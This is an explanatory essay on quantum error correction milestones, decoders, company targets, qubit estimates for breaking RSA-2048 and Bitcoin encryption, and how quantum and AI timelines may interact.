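Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits on a future machine of its own kind and about 900,000 on a competing superconducting one, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. A company's estimate of how many qubits its rival would need deserves some caution. But Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the work, thought that a scaled-up version of Quantinuum's Helios could do useful calculations with fewer than a million physical qubits.

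### From storing a qubit to computing with it

These records are for memory, which means keeping an idle logical qubit intact. Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of logical qubits. Errors fell from 950 per million operations with bare qubits to 70 per million at distance 5. A distance-7 test would have needed more qubits than Helios has.

They used only Clifford operations, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. For anything more powerful, most designs rely on magic states. The machine prepares a qubit in a particular state and uses it up to perform a non-Clifford operation. Any error in the magic state passes into the calculation, so the state has to be extremely accurate.

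Google's method for making accurate magic states is called cultivation. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025) began with a noisy magic state in a small code. A perfect magic state always passes a certain check, so they ran the check, ran the same steps in reverse and checked again. If anything looked wrong, they discarded the state and started over. They kept 8% of their attempts, and the error fell about fortyfold, to roughly one in 10,000.

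That is still far from what useful programs need. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the requirement between one error in a million and one in 100 million for some simulations, and at one in 10 billion for breaking a common type of encryption. They also moved their states into a larger surface code, as a real computer would have to do, but at distance 5 the code's own errors outweighed the improvement.

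The other missing part is a fast enough decoder, the program that uses the checks to work out which errors probably occurred. In a memory test, the decoder can run afterwards. But when a machine uses a magic state, it has to measure a qubit and choose its next operation based on the corrected result, so it must wait for the decoder. If the decoder can't keep up, a backlog of check results builds up and the calculation can slow down exponentially.

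Quantinuum announced on 2 December 2026 that a decoder on Nvidia graphics chips had guided a calculation on Helios while it was running. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reproduces the company's press release. The calculation involved seven two-way decisions, giving 128 possible paths. It used a code that packs eight logical qubits into 30 physical ones, which saves qubits but makes decoding harder. In a separate test, the decoder reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%. At that rate, a calculation of 100 layers would finish without an error about half the time, and one of 1,000 layers almost never would.

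Larger ion machines may not even need graphics chips. Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse of IonQ, a competitor of Quantinuum, found in *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) that one ordinary processor could decode programs with up to 408 logical qubits and a million non-Clifford operations. The decoding lengthened the calculations by less than 12%. No such quantum computer exists, so they assumed its speed and error rates.

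The problem is harder for superconducting chips because their rounds are about a thousand times shorter. The decoder in Google's 2024 experiment took 63 microseconds on average to return its answer, while standard designs for code-breaking machines are based on a total reaction time of 10 microseconds. Sending data to a graphics chip and back took 3.84 microseconds in NVIDIA's measurements, which would leave about 6 of the 10 microseconds for decoding.

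None of these experiments combines accurate memory, accurate magic states and live decoding at the error rates that long calculations require. Lavasani and colleagues call this combination the natural next step.

### How AI is speeding up quantum computing

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than quantum computing has helped AI. Google got its best Willow result in 2024 by using a neural network as the decoder. The network reached a Λ of 2.14, compared with 2.04 for the best conventional program.

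On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues compared two neural networks with a conventional decoder that is accurate but generally too slow to use during a calculation. At distance 7 the networks failed three and five times, and the conventional decoder three times. At distance 5 the networks did worse, with 37 and 29 failures against 17. But the networks took only about half a millisecond or less per round on one Nvidia H100, which is fast enough for an ion machine. The researchers trained them only on simulated data, so training on real data may improve them.

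AI also helps run the hardware. Google's qubits drift as their surroundings change, and engineers normally have to stop and recalibrate them. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, a learning program used the error checks as its score and adjusted the controls while the chip was working. This made the logical qubit 3.5 times as stable when the researchers added drift.

Programs for quantum computers are improving too. The resources they need depend largely on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit only if two others are both 1, because each gate uses up magic states. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a system in which a language model helped to design a code-breaking program with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in a leading design from 2025. If AI keeps improving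 quickly, people may build quantum computers sooner than they could without its help.

### What the companies have promised

Several companies have set dates for large error-corrected machines, most of them around 2029. The table gives the year each company announced its target.

| Company | Current target | Due | An earlier target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations (2025) | 2029 | 1,121 physical qubits by 2023 (2020) | Met |
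| IBM | 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations (2025) | 2033 or later | More than 4,000 physical qubits by 2025 (2022) | Missed |
| Google | A useful error-corrected computer (2021) | 2029 | Surface code on the 72-qubit Bristlecone chip (2018) | Missed on that chip |
| Quantinuum | Apollo, with hundreds of logical qubits (2024) | 2029 | Helios, with about 100 physical qubits, by 2025 (2024) | Met |
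| IonQ | 2 million physical and at least 40,000 logical qubits (2025) | 2030 | A score of 64 on its own performance measure by 2025 (2020) | Met |
| QuEra | 100 logical qubits from over 10,000 physical ones (2024) | 2026 | Over 3,000 physical qubits by 2025 (2024) | Apparently missed |

Companies have usually met modest targets set only a few years ahead, but error correction has taken longer than they expected. According to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022), people expected the surface code to be the main feature of Bristlecone, which Google announced in 2018. Six years passed before Google had a chip on which larger surface codes clearly reduced errors at a useful rate.

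The record number of physical qubits has also stopped growing. IBM and the start-up Atom Computing both announced machines with more than 1,100 qubits in late 2023. In June 2026, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reported that the best machines still had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Developers have worked on improving the quality of their qubits instead, which was probably the right choice because error rates depend strongly on it. But the targets for 2029 and 2030 require both better qubits and more of them. Even if IonQ started from 1,200 qubits, it would have to increase the number about fivefold every year to meet its target.

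### How large a machine each use needs

Quantum oracle sketching needs the fewest logical qubits, under 60 for the film reviews and blood cells. Quantinuum is already close to that number, reporting in *Skinny Logic* (2026) that it made 48 error-corrected logical qubits from Helios's 98 physical ones. It also made 94 that can detect errors but not correct them, so the machine has to discard the run and start again when it detects one.

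These 48 logical qubits are not good enough for sketching, because codes that use two physical qubits per logical one give only weak protection. Sketching turns the quantum state a little for each useful example, so a data set of a billion examples may need a billion turns, and an error rate of one in a million would ruin the result. Lowering the rate to one in 10 billion for 60 logical qubits would take about 26,000 physical qubits with the error rates measured on Helios, not counting any for magic states. At a millisecond per turn, a billion turns would take at least 12 days.

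Breaking encryption takes more logical qubits. RSA-2048, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, is secure as long as nobody can factor a certain 2,048-bit number. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring it would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney's newer design in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) needs 1,399 logical qubits. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that a machine with at most 1,200 logical and fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the encryption behind Bitcoin in minutes.

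Some estimates are lower still. Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, calculates that about 23,000 physical qubits could factor the RSA number in 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that rarely flip between 0 and 1, so the code mainly has to correct one other type of error. The estimate assumes that these flips never happen.

Better designs have reduced the requirement at least twentyfold since 2019, but the estimates depend heavily on error rates that no large machine has demonstrated. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) repeated the calculation with the measured error rates of superconducting chips. The middle estimate for RSA-2048 was 4.6 times the usual one, and the top of the 90% range was about forty times the bottom.

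| Use | Logical qubits | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle sketching on the data sets studied | Under 60 | About 26,000 at Helios's error rates, 310,000 at Willow's in 2024 |
| Breaking Bitcoin's encryption | 1,200 | Under 500,000 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 1,399 | Under 1 million |
| Hoefler's hypothetical machine | 10,000 | About 4 million at Helios's error rates, 52 million at Willow's in 2024 |

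The first and last rows use the earlier figures of 433 and 5,201 physical qubits per logical qubit, and leave out the qubits needed to make magic states.

If IBM, Google and Quantinuum meet their targets for 2029, their machines should have enough logical qubits for a first serious test of sketching, and for some problems in chemistry and physics. IBM's larger machine would have enough logical qubits for code-breaking, but its limit of a billion operations would be too low for Gidney's 2025 design. Only IonQ has promised more than 10,000 logical qubits before 2033. Its machine would still be slower than the one Hoefler and colleagues imagined, which performs an operation every 10 microseconds. An ion machine that performs one operation per round, with rounds of 1 to 5 milliseconds, would be 100 to 500 times slower.

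### Why a code-breaking date is not an AI date

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial system, asks experts each year how likely someone is to build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts put the chance, on average, at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Each average is given as a range because the experts chose from broad ranges of probability, which can be read cautiously or optimistically.

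These are the highest ten-year figures in the survey's seven years. The optimistic figure was 34% a year earlier. The panel is small, though, and has shrunk from 37 people in 2023. Ivezic (2026), a security consultant who reviewed the report, points out that the middle answer covers 30% to 70%, so the average can move noticeably if two or three people change their answers. None of the experts works in China. But several of the lower qubit estimates came out after the survey closed, and they might have made the panel more optimistic if they had come out earlier.

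Project Eleven (2026), a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, expects a code-breaking machine in 2033, possibly as early as 2030 or as late as 2042. The company benefits if people take the threat seriously, but its central date is consistent with the upper half of the experts' range.

Such a date would not necessarily be when quantum computers become useful for everything, including AI, though many people would take it that way. Factoring suits them exceptionally well. The input is a single 256-byte number, which is easy to load, whereas a language model's training text runs to trillions of words. The answer is just as short, and anyone can check it by multiplying. The code-breaker can repeat failed runs and needs only one success. Factoring also has a hidden repetition that Shor's method exploits, and nobody has found anything comparable in the training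 of neural networks.

The date is also relevant to chemistry, because a machine that can run billions of operations on more than a thousand logical qubits could also simulate difficult molecules. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to when quantum computers might start supplying AI with useful amounts of scientific data, but not to when, or whether, they will train a better chatbot.

### How earlier predictions turned out

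People have predicted before that quantum computers would soon improve AI. *Quantum Computing Forecast to Improve AI Systems Within Five Years*, Inside Quantum Technology's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that experts and business leaders expected a significant improvement in "about five years". The article also quotes Peter Chapman, then chief executive of IonQ, but he said only that a quantum computer could "soon" produce digital assistants that really understand the context of a conversation.

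The summary is undated, but the job titles in it place it between May 2019, when Chapman took over at IonQ, and April 2020, when Arvind Krishna, whom the article calls a senior vice president of IBM, became the company's chief executive. The five years therefore ended between May 2024 and April 2025. No leading AI model depended on a quantum computer by then, and none does at the end of 2026.

The digital assistants Chapman predicted did arrive, but not on the quantum hardware he expected. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on ordinary graphics chips and could follow a conversation much better than the assistants he had complained about.

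According to an undated Datamation column, apparently from around 2020, IBM expected to have a functional quantum computer in about 2025. The columnist concluded that IBM might combine it with its Watson AI system to create an accurate human-like AI before 2030. IBM has had small working quantum computers since 2016, but it now plans its first large error-corrected one for 2029. The 2030 deadline for human-like AI has not passed, but IBM would have to meet it within months of completing that machine.

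Google's executives made a more careful forecast after Willow appeared in December 2024. They expected practical uses such as drug discovery and optimisation within five years, according to KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026). That would be by about the end of 2029, and these uses could arrive without affecting AI.

Two expired or nearly expired predictions are too few to calculate a success rate, and both come from business journalism, which favours bold claims. But the forecasters made the same mistake, one that is still common. They assumed that AI needed a faster kind of computer to advance, and underestimated how far it could go on existing computers.

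### When AI may match people

Forecasts of human-level AI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks several stages, including an AI that can do all the programming in an AI company and, later, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. In the scenario, both arrive by about the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, the group moved its forecast for the programming stage to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to around 2034. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace lasts, the forecast dates could move earlier again.

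Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, has two questions about general AI. Both require a single system to pass several tests. The easier set includes a school mathematics exam, an old video game and a conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. The harder set adds difficult programming problems, assembling a model car and a longer conversation with images and sound.

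The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has the most demanding definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions). The median specialist saw an 80% chance that AI would meet this definition before 2100, and the dates in the table assume that it does.

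| Forecast | What AI must do | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, end of 2025 | Do all of an AI company's programming | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass the harder set, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, end of 2025 | Far outperform the best people at nearly every mental task | About 2034 |
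| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | The same | 2050 |

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence is harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, yet the project expects superintelligence more than a decade earlier. The forecasts differ mainly on whether AI will speed up its own development. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. It surveyed the experts in April and May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

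The earlier dates also have a weakness, because they rely heavily on progress in work that a computer can check. A system could pass every test on Metaculus and still be a poor replacement for an experienced manager. The evidence doesn't justify a range much narrower than about 2030 to about 2050.

### Four combinations of early and late

Either technology could arrive early or late, so the table covers four combinations. "Early" means around 2030 for both. "Late" means after 2036 for a quantum computer that can run billions of reliable operations, and around 2050 for AI that matches people at most mental work.

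| | Quantum computers early | Quantum computers late |
|---|---|---|
| **AI early** | AI catches up on ordinary chips, then uses quantum computers for some scientific problems | AI catches up on ordinary chips, and quantum computers play no part |
| **AI late** | People keep their lead in judgment, while AI gains some new scientific abilities | People keep their lead in judgment, and any help from hardware comes from ordinary chips |

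Quantum hardware could affect the capability gap by 2036 only in the left-hand column. If AI is also early, it will have caught up with people before quantum computers can contribute much. Quantum computers could then extend AI's lead in fields such as chemistry. Six years is a short time for this, because an early machine might produce only about 90 difficult energy calculations a year. But an AI that can do research would presumably choose those calculations well, and it might find a quantum algorithm for machine learning that people have missed.

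The scenario closest to the popular forecast is one in which AI catches up late and quantum computers arrive early, because people would still be ahead when the new hardware became available. But simulating molecules would not give an AI system better judgment. For quantum hardware to improve judgment, somebody would first have to discover an algorithm that makes training much faster. That would have to happen by the early 2030s to leave time to build a suitable machine and train a competitive model on it. Nothing rules this out, but no current result suggests it will happen.

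In the right-hand column, even an excellent algorithm would not help in time, because there would be no machine to run it on. This column is more than twice as likely as the other on the cautious reading of the Global Risk Institute's survey, and about equally likely on the optimistic reading.

The two dates also affect each other. Early AI makes early quantum computers more likely, because it can improve decoders, controls and circuit designs. It can do less to shorten the time it takes to build and test machines with hundreds of thousands of qubits. Better AI also improves the methods for ordinary computers that quantum computers have to beat, as it has already done in chemistry, so quantum computers could arrive sooner but be useful for fewer problems.
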